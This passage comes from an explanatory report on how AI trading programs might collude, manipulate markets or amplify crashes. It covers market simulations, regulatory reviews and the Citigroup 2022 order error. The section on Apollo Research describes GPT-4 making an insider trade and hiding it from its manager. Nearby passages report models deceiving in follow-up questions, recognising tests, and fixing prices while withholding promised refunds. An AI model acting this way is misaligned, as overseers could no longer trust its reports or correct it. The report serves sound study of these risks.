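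Regulators can test some of these ideas in advance. Breeden says the Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, on simulated markets that could reveal which features of an AI agent encourage herding. The simulations could also test whether agents behave better when their goals include market stability. Danielsson and Uthemann want to go further and connect central banks' own AI directly to private firms' systems, so that the authorities could check how each system would respond to a shock and share the results with the others. This would address the loop more directly than testing any single program, but it would also give firms a reason to train their systems to give reassuring answers, as Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge.

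## Trading programs that learn to collude, manipulate or deceive

A trading program can also learn harmful behaviour that its owners never intended. Reinforcement learning makes a program more likely to repeat the kinds of orders that raised its reward in the past, even if they did so by harming others. If misleading other traders is profitable and the reward doesn't penalise it, training can produce a program that misleads them.

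Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, showed how simple such a strategy can be. In 2007 and 2008, they noticed that an American broker's program changed its price for certain rarely traded shares by the same amount after every trade, however small. They bought in many small lots to push the price up, then sold their whole holding to the program at the higher price. Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them of market manipulation in 2012. Larsen and Veiby understood what they were doing, but a learning program could come to make the same trades because they had been profitable, and its owner might never find out why.

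A program that has learned to manipulate prices makes money for its owner, so nobody at the firm has an obvious reason to investigate. It has no faulty line of code to find, and it passes any test of whether it earns a profit within its limits. By contrast, when a software fault hit Knight Capital in 2012, the firm lost nearly four times its profit for the previous year and its staff tried frantically to stop the program, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Financial World of AI*.

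Hall (2024), in the Bank of England speech *Monsters in the deep?*, calls these two problems "model failure" and "model misspecification". In a model failure, the system doesn't do what people asked. Hall's example is an image classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon after a change to the picture too small for people to see. In a misspecification, the system does what people asked, but the request turns out to be a mistake. A firm reasonably asks its program to make a profit. But the public needs accurate prices and enough liquidity, and the program can sometimes make more profit by worsening both.

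### The simulated market of Dou, Goldstein and Ji

The most detailed evidence on learned collusion comes from *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji. They simulated a market to see whether trading programs would learn to compete less aggressively with one another without communicating. They used simulation because the mathematics of several programs learning at once is very hard and data on real trading programs is scarce, according to Goldstein's slides for the European Central Bank.

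The simulated market extends a standard model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each round, a share has a new true value, which a few informed speculators know. Each speculator decides how much to buy or sell. Other traders place random orders, called noise, for reasons unrelated to the share's value. A market maker sees only the total of all these orders and sets the price, trying both to price the share accurately and to avoid being left holding too much of it. The price follows a simple rule:

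price = usual value + λ × (speculators' orders + random orders)

Here λ is how far an order for one share moves the price. Because the speculators' orders move the price against them, each has to decide how aggressively to trade.

Suppose there are two speculators, the usual value is €50, today's true value is €51.20, and λ is €0.001. Leaving out the random orders, these are some possible outcomes:

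| Shares bought by A and B | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 each | €50.80 | €160 | €160 |
| 300 each | €50.60 | €180 | €180 |
| 450 and 300 | €50.75 | €202.50 | €135 |

If each speculator maximizes its own profit given what the other buys, both buy 400 shares. In a cartel, each would buy 300 and both would earn more. But each could then earn still more by buying 450 while the other kept to 300, so a cartel normally needs some way to punish cheating.

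Dou, Goldstein and Ji replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs, the common type of reinforcement learning that stores an estimate Q for each action in each situation. The situation includes the share's current value and the previous round's price. After each round, the program updates its estimate for the order it just placed:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

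The learning rate α sets how much one result changes the estimate, and ρ sets how much future profits count. At first the programs mostly try orders at random, then gradually choose the order with the highest Q more often, until their behaviour settles. They start with no information about the market, exchange no messages and have no access to each other's orders.

The researchers measured collusion by where the programs' average profit π falls between the competitive and cartel levels:

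Δ = (π − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition, and a Δ of 1 means the programs earn as much as a cartel. In the example, speculators who bought 350 shares each would make €175, so Δ would be (175 − 160) / (180 − 160) = 0.75.

The programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than competition would have allowed. According to Hall's summary, their profits in some settings came close to those of a full cartel. No one had programmed them to cooperate. They cooperated for two different reasons, depending on how noisy the market was.

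### Punishment in quiet markets

When there is little noise, each program can detect cheating from the price. Suppose random orders typically move the price by €0.01. If both programs buy 300 shares, the price should be very close to €50.60. A price of €50.75 almost certainly means one of them bought more.

The programs learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy, in which they trade cautiously while prices look normal and more aggressively for a time after an abnormal price. In the example, cheating earns A an extra €22.50 once. If B then buys 400 shares and A's best response is to do the same, A makes €160 a round instead of €180. After two such rounds, A has lost €40, which is more than it gained by cheating. A program can learn this from its own results, because its estimates of what cheating earns come to include the lower profits in the rounds that follow.

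*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that this kind of collusion arises only when prices are not too efficient and the speculators' information advantage is not too large. The collusion closely resembles what Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 in programs that set the prices of goods, which also learned to keep prices high by punishing any rival that cut its prices.

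### A learning mistake in noisy markets

If random orders typically move the price by €1, a rival's cheating, which moves it by €0.15, is impossible to detect, so punishment cannot work. The programs still earned more than competitive profits, because of a flaw in how they learned.

The flaw affects large orders most. Noise of €1 a share changes the profit on 300 shares by €300 but changes the profit on 450 shares by €450. Say a program has correctly estimated that, with its rival buying 300, an order for 450 shares earns €202.50 on average and an order for 300 earns €180. Then it buys 450 in a very unlucky round, when noise raises the price by €2, and loses €697.50. With a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring future rounds, its new estimate for the large order is

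(0.9 × 202.50) + (0.1 × −697.50) = €112.50

The small order now looks better, so the program switches to it. As the program experiments less at random, it may never place the large order often enough to correct its estimate. A lucky result causes no lasting error, because the program keeps placing that order and soon learns its true average. Small orders can also do badly by chance, but their results vary less, so the program's estimates for them are less likely to end up badly wrong.

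Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this "artificial stupidity", and the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence". Each program gives up profit by avoiding large orders, but because they all make this mistake, they compete less and all earn more. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* reports that this route to collusion persists even in efficient markets. It also points out that a market can price shares well despite naive traders if their errors are independent and so tend to cancel out, but these programs all make the same error.

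Both forms of collusion make prices less accurate, so companies and investors who rely on prices learn less from them. In the example, competing speculators move the price from €50 to €50.80, two thirds of the way to the true value, while colluding speculators move it only to €50.60, or halfway.

The research also found lower liquidity, which is easy to explain when noise is small. If speculators buy 800 shares in total when a share is worth €1.20 more than usual, each share they buy indicates €0.0015 of extra value. If they buy only 600, each indicates €0.002. A market maker who learns this from past trades will raise the price further for every order, including orders from people who have no special information and just want to invest their savings.

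None of this comes close to a catastrophe. Collusion of this kind would cost other investors money without their noticing, though it would also reduce liquidity, so forced sales would move prices further.

### Programs that plan a bubble

A later study by the same three researchers is more relevant to crashes. The programs in the first study reacted to the current situation. Those in the later study use "AI planning", or "coupled Q-learning", and learn to coordinate on whole price paths. They trade alongside trend followers, whom Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) calls positive-feedback investors.

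In a simple example, a share is worth €50 and nothing about the company changes. Two programs buy the share together and push the price to €52, paying €51 on average. Investors who follow trends notice the rise and buy 1.5 times as many shares as the programs did, which takes the price to €55. The programs then sell everything, for an average of €54, and the price drops to €53. The trend followers notice the fall and sell too, and the price returns to €50. The programs have made €3 on each share they bought, all of it from the trend followers.

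Each program depends on the other. If one bought alone, the price would rise only half as far and attract fewer trend followers. If one sold before the other, it would get a better price and leave its partner with a smaller profit. In the ECB slides, the programs learned to create bubbles by trading aggressively in tandem and then to unwind their positions together in "crash-like" reversals. Prices became more volatile and the market more fragile.

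In 1990 the economists Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed that, in theory, well-informed human traders can profit by buying ahead of trend followers, which pushes the price away from its true value. The newer simulations suggest that programs can find and coordinate on such a strategy through learning alone.

This is potentially much more harmful than ordinary collusion, because it rewards programs for finding the chain reactions of buying or selling that firms and regulators want to avoid. But a simulated bubble in one share, planned by two programs, is still far from a systemic crisis. The size of such a bubble depends on how much money follows trends, and the damage afterwards depends on how much of that money is borrowed.

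### Wellman on learned manipulation

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, warned about learned manipulation years before these simulations. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he described programs that profit from arbitrage, such as buying a share for $30 in one market and selling it for $32 in another. This is legal and usually useful, since it brings the two prices together. But a program might learn by itself to create price gaps with misleading orders.

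Spoofing, a common way to mislead other traders, means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can trade against them. It would work easily on the simple price predictor from the earlier example of an automated trade. If a spoofer adds a false order to buy 5,000 shares, the imbalance in the order book rises from 0.38 to (5,900 − 400) / 6,300, or 0.87, and the predicted price rises from €50.03 to €50.06. The spoofer can then sell shares to the program for more than it would otherwise have paid, and cancel the false order.

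Wellman's group reproduced spoofing in simulated markets to learn when it works and how to detect it. Spoofing succeeded against traders who used the order book to predict prices. Those traders also made market prices more accurate, so a market where everyone ignored the order book would be safe from spoofers but have less accurate prices.

In those simulations, people wrote the spoofing strategy. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), by Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García-Arenas, derives the conditions under which a market maker's learning program will discover manipulation. They found that programs manipulate more often when their owners tolerate more risk from holding shares. Using Nasdaq order data, they concluded that conditions in the real market were suitable for programs to learn manipulation. This makes learned manipulation considerably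 more plausible, but it doesn't show that any program in use has done it.

In 2020 Xintong Wang and Wellman trained one program to disguise a manipulator's orders as those of an ordinary market maker, and another to tell the two apart. The disguised orders looked quite different from the manipulator's original ones. Wang and Wellman suggested using such examples to train better detectors, but a manipulator could use the same method to evade them.

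### The language model that hid a tip

A 2023 experiment by the British research group Apollo Research showed that language-model agents can deceive people without any training in a market. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a trader at an invented firm. It could read messages, look up information, place simulated trades and write out its reasoning in a private space.

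The researchers then put GPT-4 under pressure. Its manager wrote that the company was struggling and needed better results, its search for good trades failed, and a colleague forecast a bad quarter. Another trader passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that trading on such information was illegal, and it acknowledged the risk in its written reasoning.

It made the trade in roughly three quarters of runs. When it explained the purchase to its manager, it hid the tip about nine times out of ten and gave some other reason, such as market trends. It usually repeated the lie when the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger. It behaved this way less often when it was under less pressure or was told not to break the law.

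The experiment is relevant to supervision because a manager who judged GPT-4 by its reports would have seen a sensible trade and a believable explanation. It does not show reinforcement learning discovering a profitable trick, since no one had trained GPT-4 to maximise trading profit. The scenario was also contrived, as the researchers chose the pressure and the tip to see whether the model would deceive.

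GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later results are mixed:

- In 2025 Apollo researchers gave the same scenario to Llama 3.3, a newer model from Meta, and used its concealment to test a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity. Across this and other tests, the detector caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers when set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations by mistake. The researchers still considered it too weak to serve as a robust defence.
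- In Apollo's wider tests of December 2024, which did not involve trading, OpenAI's o1 kept up its deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions.
- In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a rule against covert actions before acting. Such actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was in a test, and this accounted for some of the improvement.
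- In February 2026 the company Andon Labs told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to make money from a simulated vending-machine business. It fixed prices with rivals and promised refunds that it did not pay.

In 2024, Claudia Biancotti and colleagues at the Bank of Italy asked twelve language models to play the head of a cryptocurrency exchange who could secretly use customers' money to pay the company's debts. The models differed greatly in how readily they did so, and higher expected profits and weaker regulation generally made misuse more likely.

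Newer models are not reliably honest under pressure, but training can reduce deception substantially, and the instructions matter a lot. The largest doubt is that some models behave better when they recognise a test. Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden raised this problem in June and compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and act differently when someone is watching, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). Even if an agent passes every test, the firm using it still needs to check the agent's actual orders and messages.

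### Jonathan Hall's warnings in 2024 and 2026

Jonathan Hall, the member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee quoted earlier on herding, has discussed these dangers in two speeches. In May 2024, he described two imaginary trading programs based on deep neural networks, which are models with many layers and millions or billions of learned settings.

"Val" estimates what assets are worth. Hall worried mainly that Val might be brittle and that many firms might end up using something like it. Hall compared this to the 1990s, when the hedge fund LTCM nearly collapsed after other firms had copied its trades.

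"Flo" predicts what other traders will do. Hall thought programs like Flo might collude, citing Dou, Goldstein and Ji. Flo might also learn that it makes the most money in unstable markets, which would give it an incentive to make any shock worse. That incentive could stay hidden until a shock arrived.

Hall suggested training Flo to follow regulators' rules, perhaps by a method Anthropic published in 2022, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. Firms would then test whether the program had learned to value compliance itself, "rather than just not getting caught". Hall also wanted firms to try programs in simulated markets with other learning programs, set strict loss limits, and run stress tests that search for hidden tendencies to amplify shocks. Managers would remain responsible for what their programs did, even if a simplified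 explanation of the model had suggested it would behave differently.

The rulebook idea is sensible for spoofing, which the rules already forbid, but it would do less about price-trigger collusion, because the programs might not be breaking any rule. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) explains that American antitrust law often requires evidence of intentional coordination, and programs that learn separately provide none. Even an audit of a program's data and learning method may not reveal whether it has learned to collude.

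In 2024 Hall said the risks came from programs that firms might one day use, "rather than anything I am seeing in the market today". Hall added that trading firms were rightly cautious. Hall's understanding was that they used deep learning to look for trading signals but put those signals into simpler, more predictable programs.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech called *Principals and Agents*, given at a Deutsche Bank workshop on quantitative finance, according to the Bank of England's *Speeches* page. In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent, who may have different aims. The next day, Jakubowski reported Hall's warning about volatility, liquidity and collusion.

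Hall describes largely the same dangers as in 2024, still as things that could happen, but the technology is now closer. The 2024 speech was an "extended thought experiment" about programs that might replace human traders, in which Hall asked whether they were possible even in theory. In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank would keep checking whether AI use was growing as it expected and whether there was "a new risk we haven't thought about". By November 2026, financial firms were already using agents with limited autonomy, and the whole committee published its assessment of them two weeks after Hall's later speech.

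Many traders still think the danger is some way off. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that they expect the risk of rogue agents, and the value of human relationships, to protect their jobs for a while. Traders have an interest in that forecast, but it suggests that fear of misbehaviour is slowing the use of agents. At an Academy of Social Sciences event, *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, Hall called financial markets an obvious place to test AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because markets already have rules that balance profit against the public good.

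### From simulations to live markets

The simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, with one share, a few nearly identical programs and conditions that stay the same while the programs learn. Small changes to the learning method can also change the result. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, identical simple programs that don't take their rivals into account always ended up colluding if they chose their actions without randomness, but never did in the long run under many methods that kept some randomness. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), collusion between simple programs disappeared when they explored more carefully or worked out what their other options would have earned.

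These results give good reason to doubt that the "artificial stupidity" route would last in a real market. A firm that corrected the mistake could place larger orders and earn more than its rivals, so competition should gradually eliminate the mistake. This argument is weaker for price-trigger collusion, because a firm that understands the punishment has good reason to avoid triggering it.

Learning speed is another obstacle to collusion. Some programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude, although *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that a more modern method could do it within 50,000. In 36% of Frick's simulations, the programs learned punishments strong enough to make a single round of cheating unprofitable. Those programs set prices for goods, but the 50,000 figure gives a rough idea of how quickly trading programs might learn to collude.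 That many rounds would take just over two American trading days at one decision a second, but about 200 years at one decision a day. Learned collusion is therefore far more plausible in high-frequency trading than in long-term investment, unless the programs learn in a simulator first.

Language models may not need to learn in a market before they can collude. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly reached high prices in a simulated market. Harmless-looking differences in the agents' instructions changed how high the prices went.

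Real rivals also adapt. In the earlier example, a third informed trader who saw two colluding speculators buy 300 shares each would do best to buy another 300. The price would rise to €50.90, and each speculator's profit would fall from €180 to €90, the same as each would earn if all three competed. Collusion is hard to maintain when newcomers can get the same information. Goldstein's ECB slides also mention early theoretical work in which humans may still have an advantage over AI traders in many cases.

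However, competition can take years to correct such a problem. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on Nasdaq rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The dealers were people, and many firms could have undercut them. The dealers' firms later paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit by investors.

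That case also suggests that surveillance can work, since Christie and Schultz found the pattern in ordinary price data without seeing any messages between dealers. Exchanges and regulators routinely search trading records for signs of manipulation, such as large orders that a trader keeps cancelling. EU law makes this somewhat easier by defining manipulation largely by its effects, so regulators don't always have to prove intent. But surveillance works best on patterns that people already recognise. Several years ago, Wellman thought that American regulators were "really outgunned" technologically, though that may have changed.

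In the well-documented cases of automated manipulation, people designed the programs to manipulate markets. In 2014 the American firm Athena Capital Research paid $1 million to settle charges that it had used a program to push closing prices with a rush of trades in the last seconds of the day. A year later, a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing with a program he had asked a programmer to write. In both cases, investigators could point to human plans and instructions, which would not exist if a program had learned the strategy by itself.

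The closest real-world evidence of learned collusion comes from a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, who had to infer which stations had adopted pricing software from 2017 onwards. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it, and the increase took about a year to appear. This is what one would expect if the programs had gradually learned not to undercut each other, but the researchers could not see how the software worked.

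There is no comparable evidence from financial markets, and none of the trading research described here documents a live program that learned to collude or manipulate on its own. This lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring. Wellman said that outsiders did not know how much manipulation was already automated, because firms keep their methods secret, and the victims of learned collusion might notice nothing except slightly worse prices.

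## What developers and operators of trading systems attend to

Whether trading firms neglect tail risk, as premise 3 claims, depends on whether the risk is to the firm, the market or the world. A firm could employ fifty people to prevent its own bankruptcy and nobody to study how its selling would affect everyone else. It could also worry about both and never have considered whether AI might contribute to millions of deaths. Attention to each of these risks would leave different evidence.

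| What the firm attends to | Staff and spending | Tests and limits | Policies and conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own ruin | Risk managers who can overrule traders | Caps on orders and total losses; practice with the kill switch | Stops trading when something looks wrong, then looks for the cause |
| Damage to the market | Compliance staff who understand the programs; surveillance for manipulation | Simulated crashes that include the program's own effect on prices | Reports faults and near misses to exchanges and regulators |
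| Global catastrophe | Researchers on extreme AI risks | Tests for dangerous abilities | A published policy that sets conditions for stopping |

Supervisors rely heavily on documents because they are the easiest evidence to check. A firm's conduct shows more about what it attends to, because the firm can write a policy at little expense but gives up profit whenever a limit blocks a profitable trade.

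### The FCA's review of ten trading firms

Some of the most direct recent evidence comes from the *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). FCA supervisors examined ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money. They read each firm's assessment of its own compliance, asked for further data and met the firms.

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls and seem to have been careful about their own losses. Many ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. They introduced new programs slowly, starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many also reviewed an established program as thoroughly as a new one when they moved it to a new market, and some required a senior manager to approve every change, however minor.

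The FCA was less satisfied with how firms checked their effect on the market. Some tested their programs on the most turbulent periods in the historical data and added new crises soon after they happened. Others used unsophisticated simulations or seemed to consider too few scenarios. Firms that bought algorithms from a supplier relied on the supplier's simulations. Some firms mainly tested whether a program worked, so one that had learned to mislead other traders could easily pass. These firms left most checks for manipulation to surveillance after the trades.

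At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge traders on how the algorithms behaved. Some firms had underinvested in surveillance, and some left a few employees to handle a large number of alerts.

Ten firms is a small sample. Even if the FCA had picked them at random, finding adequate controls at all ten would not rule out that about a quarter of all such firms have inadequate ones, since that result would still occur about 5% of the time (0.74^10). The supervisors also relied mostly on documents and meetings, which cannot fully show how a control would perform under stress. Apart from the controls that all ten firms had, the FCA mostly reported what "some" or "many" firms did, without giving numbers.

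The follow-up was light. The FCA had required two firms to give attestations, or formal assurances that they would make improvements, according to its freedom of information response, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). It had requested no further data since finishing the review, though it had published the review only about a month earlier.

### How well firms understand their AI

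A pre-trade limit works even if nobody at the firm understands the model behind the order. But the firm needs to know much more about the model to judge how it would behave in a crash and how that would affect other traders.

Many financial firms don't fully understand the AI they use. For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 firms, including banks and insurers. Three quarters used AI, and nearly half of those had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022.

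By the time of the October survey described earlier, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), adoption had reached 86%, as reported by Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire. More of the results appear in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times:

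- Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important.
- Only 24% of firms said they understood these suppliers' systems in depth.
- 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances that the systems were safe.
- Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing arrangements that firms reported.

The surveys used different questions, so their results cannot show whether understanding has improved. A high-frequency firm that writes its own models also probably understands them better than an insurer understands software it has bought.

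Firms seem careful about letting AI agents trade. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades in the following year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to ifeng (凤凰网), where "AI" presumably means agents and similar systems, not statistical predictors. This fits Hall's remark in 2024 that trading firms were rightly cautious.

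In the United States, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, examined the regulatory filings of 100 of the largest money managers. Of the 75 that disclosed using AI, only 24 also disclosed a formal policy for governing it. Some of the other 51 may have had a policy and not mentioned it. Most firms that trade only their own money also don't appear in these filings, because they have no clients to advise and so don't have to file.

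Aldridge and Krawciw also report that 88% of finance professionals in a LinkedIn poll had no working governance framework for AI agents. The poll was informal and its respondents chose to take part, so the figure deserves little weight. Aldridge and Krawciw suggest the true share is probably even higher, since people interested in AI were more likely to answer. But people frustrated by their employer's lack of a policy may also have been more likely to answer, so the true share could also be lower.

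Their argument about retraining is more persuasive. Pre-trade limits restrict what a program may do, but they don't show whether it still behaves as it did when the firm tested it. If a firm tests a model in January and retrains it every month without repeating the tests, by December it is trading with an untested model. The model's orders may all be within the size limits even if its reasons for placing them have changed. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore want firms to review a program's reward as carefully as any other risk policy, because the reward determines what each round of training encourages.

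### Citigroup's error of 2 May 2022

Even a long list of controls can fail to stop a simple mistake. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of a clear recent example at Citigroup's London trading business.

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the order screen's box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the value of the sale. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

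The trader then checked the total in a field that multiplied the number of units by the previous day's closing price. The data feed for that price was down, so the software used −1 and the field displayed −58,000,000. This looked like the expected number, so the trader continued without checking the other fields, which displayed the correct value.

A pop-up then showed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could override most of them, called soft blocks, but not the few hard blocks. One soft block applied to any basket of shares worth more than $100 million, but because of the missing price, its message stated only that the system could not find the total. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once. A second pop-up showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

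This is what happened to the orders:

| Stage | Number of orders | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on the order screen cancelled some | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejected some because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended some after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
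| No automatic control stopped the rest | 42 | $25 billion |

The controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, but the rest was still more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10, about 14 minutes after placing them. It sold so little partly because the execution algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day and worked as intended.

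The most important check missing in London was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion in 2022. The mistaken basket was 111 times that size, so the same block would have cancelled all of it. London had a hard limit of $2 billion on the order for each company's shares, but that was more than 30 times the value of the whole intended sale.

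Another control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error. The control suspended only eight orders on the day of the error.

The staff monitoring the orders also missed the error. The team that normally did this was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff phoned other trading desks and searched the newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team's system filtered out nearly all the relevant alerts. The trader noticed the mistake on a risk screen that showed a large and growing bet against European shares, and cancelled the orders. The separate monitoring team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes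 later, got no reply, and followed up after four hours.

An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The regulators say only that the fall coincided with the sales, but the timing makes a connection hard to doubt. Citigroup lost $48 million.

### Citigroup's earlier warnings

Citigroup had known for years that its controls were weak. In its *Final Notice* (2024), the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, lists repeated warnings from supervisors and the firm's own auditors. Auditors judged 79% of the controls they reviewed at the type of desk involved to be effective in 2018, and 61% in 2020. In another audit in 2020, auditors found that managers did not monitor how often traders overrode soft blocks, and warned that mistaken orders could disrupt the market.

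A fault at Citigroup in May 2021 should have been a particularly clear warning. The bank's technology staff had switched off a check that duplicated another, and a bug switched off several more along with it. Months later, a program began generating about 600 orders a second for one share, and it had produced more than a million by the time staff stopped it. The monitoring teams received no alert because the alert depended on one of the checks the bug had disabled.

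The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time instead of following an order through all of them. Separate tests can miss a gap between two systems that each work as designed. An end-to-end test with an implausibly large basket might well have exposed the missing limit.

Citigroup was therefore not entirely inattentive. Its auditors found many of the problems, and in 2021 it gave the PRA a list of 59 improvements to make. The PRA acknowledges that the firm fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff identified before June 2022. But its London system had gone nine years without the basket limit. Citigroup added the limit eleven days after the error, so technical difficulty can hardly explain the delay.

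The PRA and the FCA fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total. Germany's regulator fined the bank's European arm €12.975 million for lacking effective limits on its trading systems, according to BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million to settle US charges over badly chosen limits in its trading controls, which had allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day.

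Enforcement cases cannot show how common such failures are, because regulators write them up only when something has gone wrong. Incidents are also hard to count because, as Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025) explain in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, financial firms report trading faults to regulators in confidence. When they searched the main public databases of AI incidents in December 2024, several trading incidents reported in the news or on regulators' websites were missing. They contrast this with aviation, where pilots and controllers can report near misses without fear of punishment and the whole industry can learn from the reports.

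In their leading example, they write that the International Monetary Fund linked the fall in Japanese and American shares on 5 August 2024 to algorithmic trading, but the IMF official they cite suggested only that AI-driven strategies may have influenced it. A public record of incidents would be more useful if it separated established causes from suspected ones.

### Ruin and market damage compared

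The reply that trading firms manage risk professionally is mostly right about the risk of their own ruin. The FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at every firm it reviewed, and most firms still do not use AI agents in trading decisions. Citigroup's $48 million loss is only weak evidence against this, because it was too small to threaten the bank.

The Citigroup case is much stronger evidence about damage to the market. The error caused the bank a small loss and some embarrassment, but it probably also caused a sharp fall in prices across Europe. The weaknesses that the FCA found in 2025, such as unsophisticated stress tests and overworked surveillance staff, also concern harm to others more than harm to the firm. Developers pay some attention to harm to others, but critics are right that this attention is uneven.

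No firm can fully manage the risk of simultaneous selling alone, because that risk depends on other firms' positions, which its risk managers usually cannot see. Aldridge and Krawciw make this point about funds that train similar models on the same public news.

Firms are at least aware that AI is a problem for the financial system. In the Bank of England's regular survey on threats to financial stability, many more respondents than before named AI among the most likely risks and among the hardest to manage (Davidson, 2026, *BoE Finds More Finance Firms Challenged By AI*). In February, people from the industry told the Bank that the usual methods of checking and controlling models were under strain (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). However, naming a risk in a survey takes much less effort than changing how a firm trades.

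The central banks' simulated markets, described earlier, are one attempt to fill a gap that individual firms cannot fill. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), Sarah Breeden cited the Bank's simulations and scenario analysis in April, in reply to a parliamentary committee that had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The simulations will protect the market only if firms or regulators act on the results.

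### What firms publish about catastrophic AI risk

Companies that build general AI have published a good deal about global catastrophe. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, describe abilities that would require stronger safeguards, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies also publish results from testing their models for these abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish similar policies. None was a trading firm, but the promise was meant for companies building the most capable general models.

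A published policy lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did, but it does not guarantee good conduct, because these companies write their own rules and can change them. OpenAI's 2025 policy, for example, allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

Quantitative trading firms are not known for publishing anything similar, and supervisors have had little reason to ask for it. The FCA's review covered governance, testing, trading controls and market abuse, so a firm could have done perfectly on it without considering a global catastrophe.

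Their silence is still weak evidence of neglect, because even a firm that took the danger seriously would probably say nothing in public. Trading firms guard the details of their models, and many have no outside customers to reassure. Suppose that one trading firm in five takes catastrophic AI risk seriously, that 5% of those firms would publish something about it, and that 1% of the others would too. If a firm has published nothing, the probability that it takes the risk seriously is

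(0.20 × 0.95) / [(0.20 × 0.95) + (0.80 × 0.99)] ≈ 19%

which is almost the same as before. Silence from a company building general AI would be more informative, because publishing is normal there. If 90% of the serious companies and 30% of the others published a policy, the same calculation would give

(0.20 × 0.10) / [(0.20 × 0.10) + (0.80 × 0.70)] ≈ 3%

The percentages are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of company is real.

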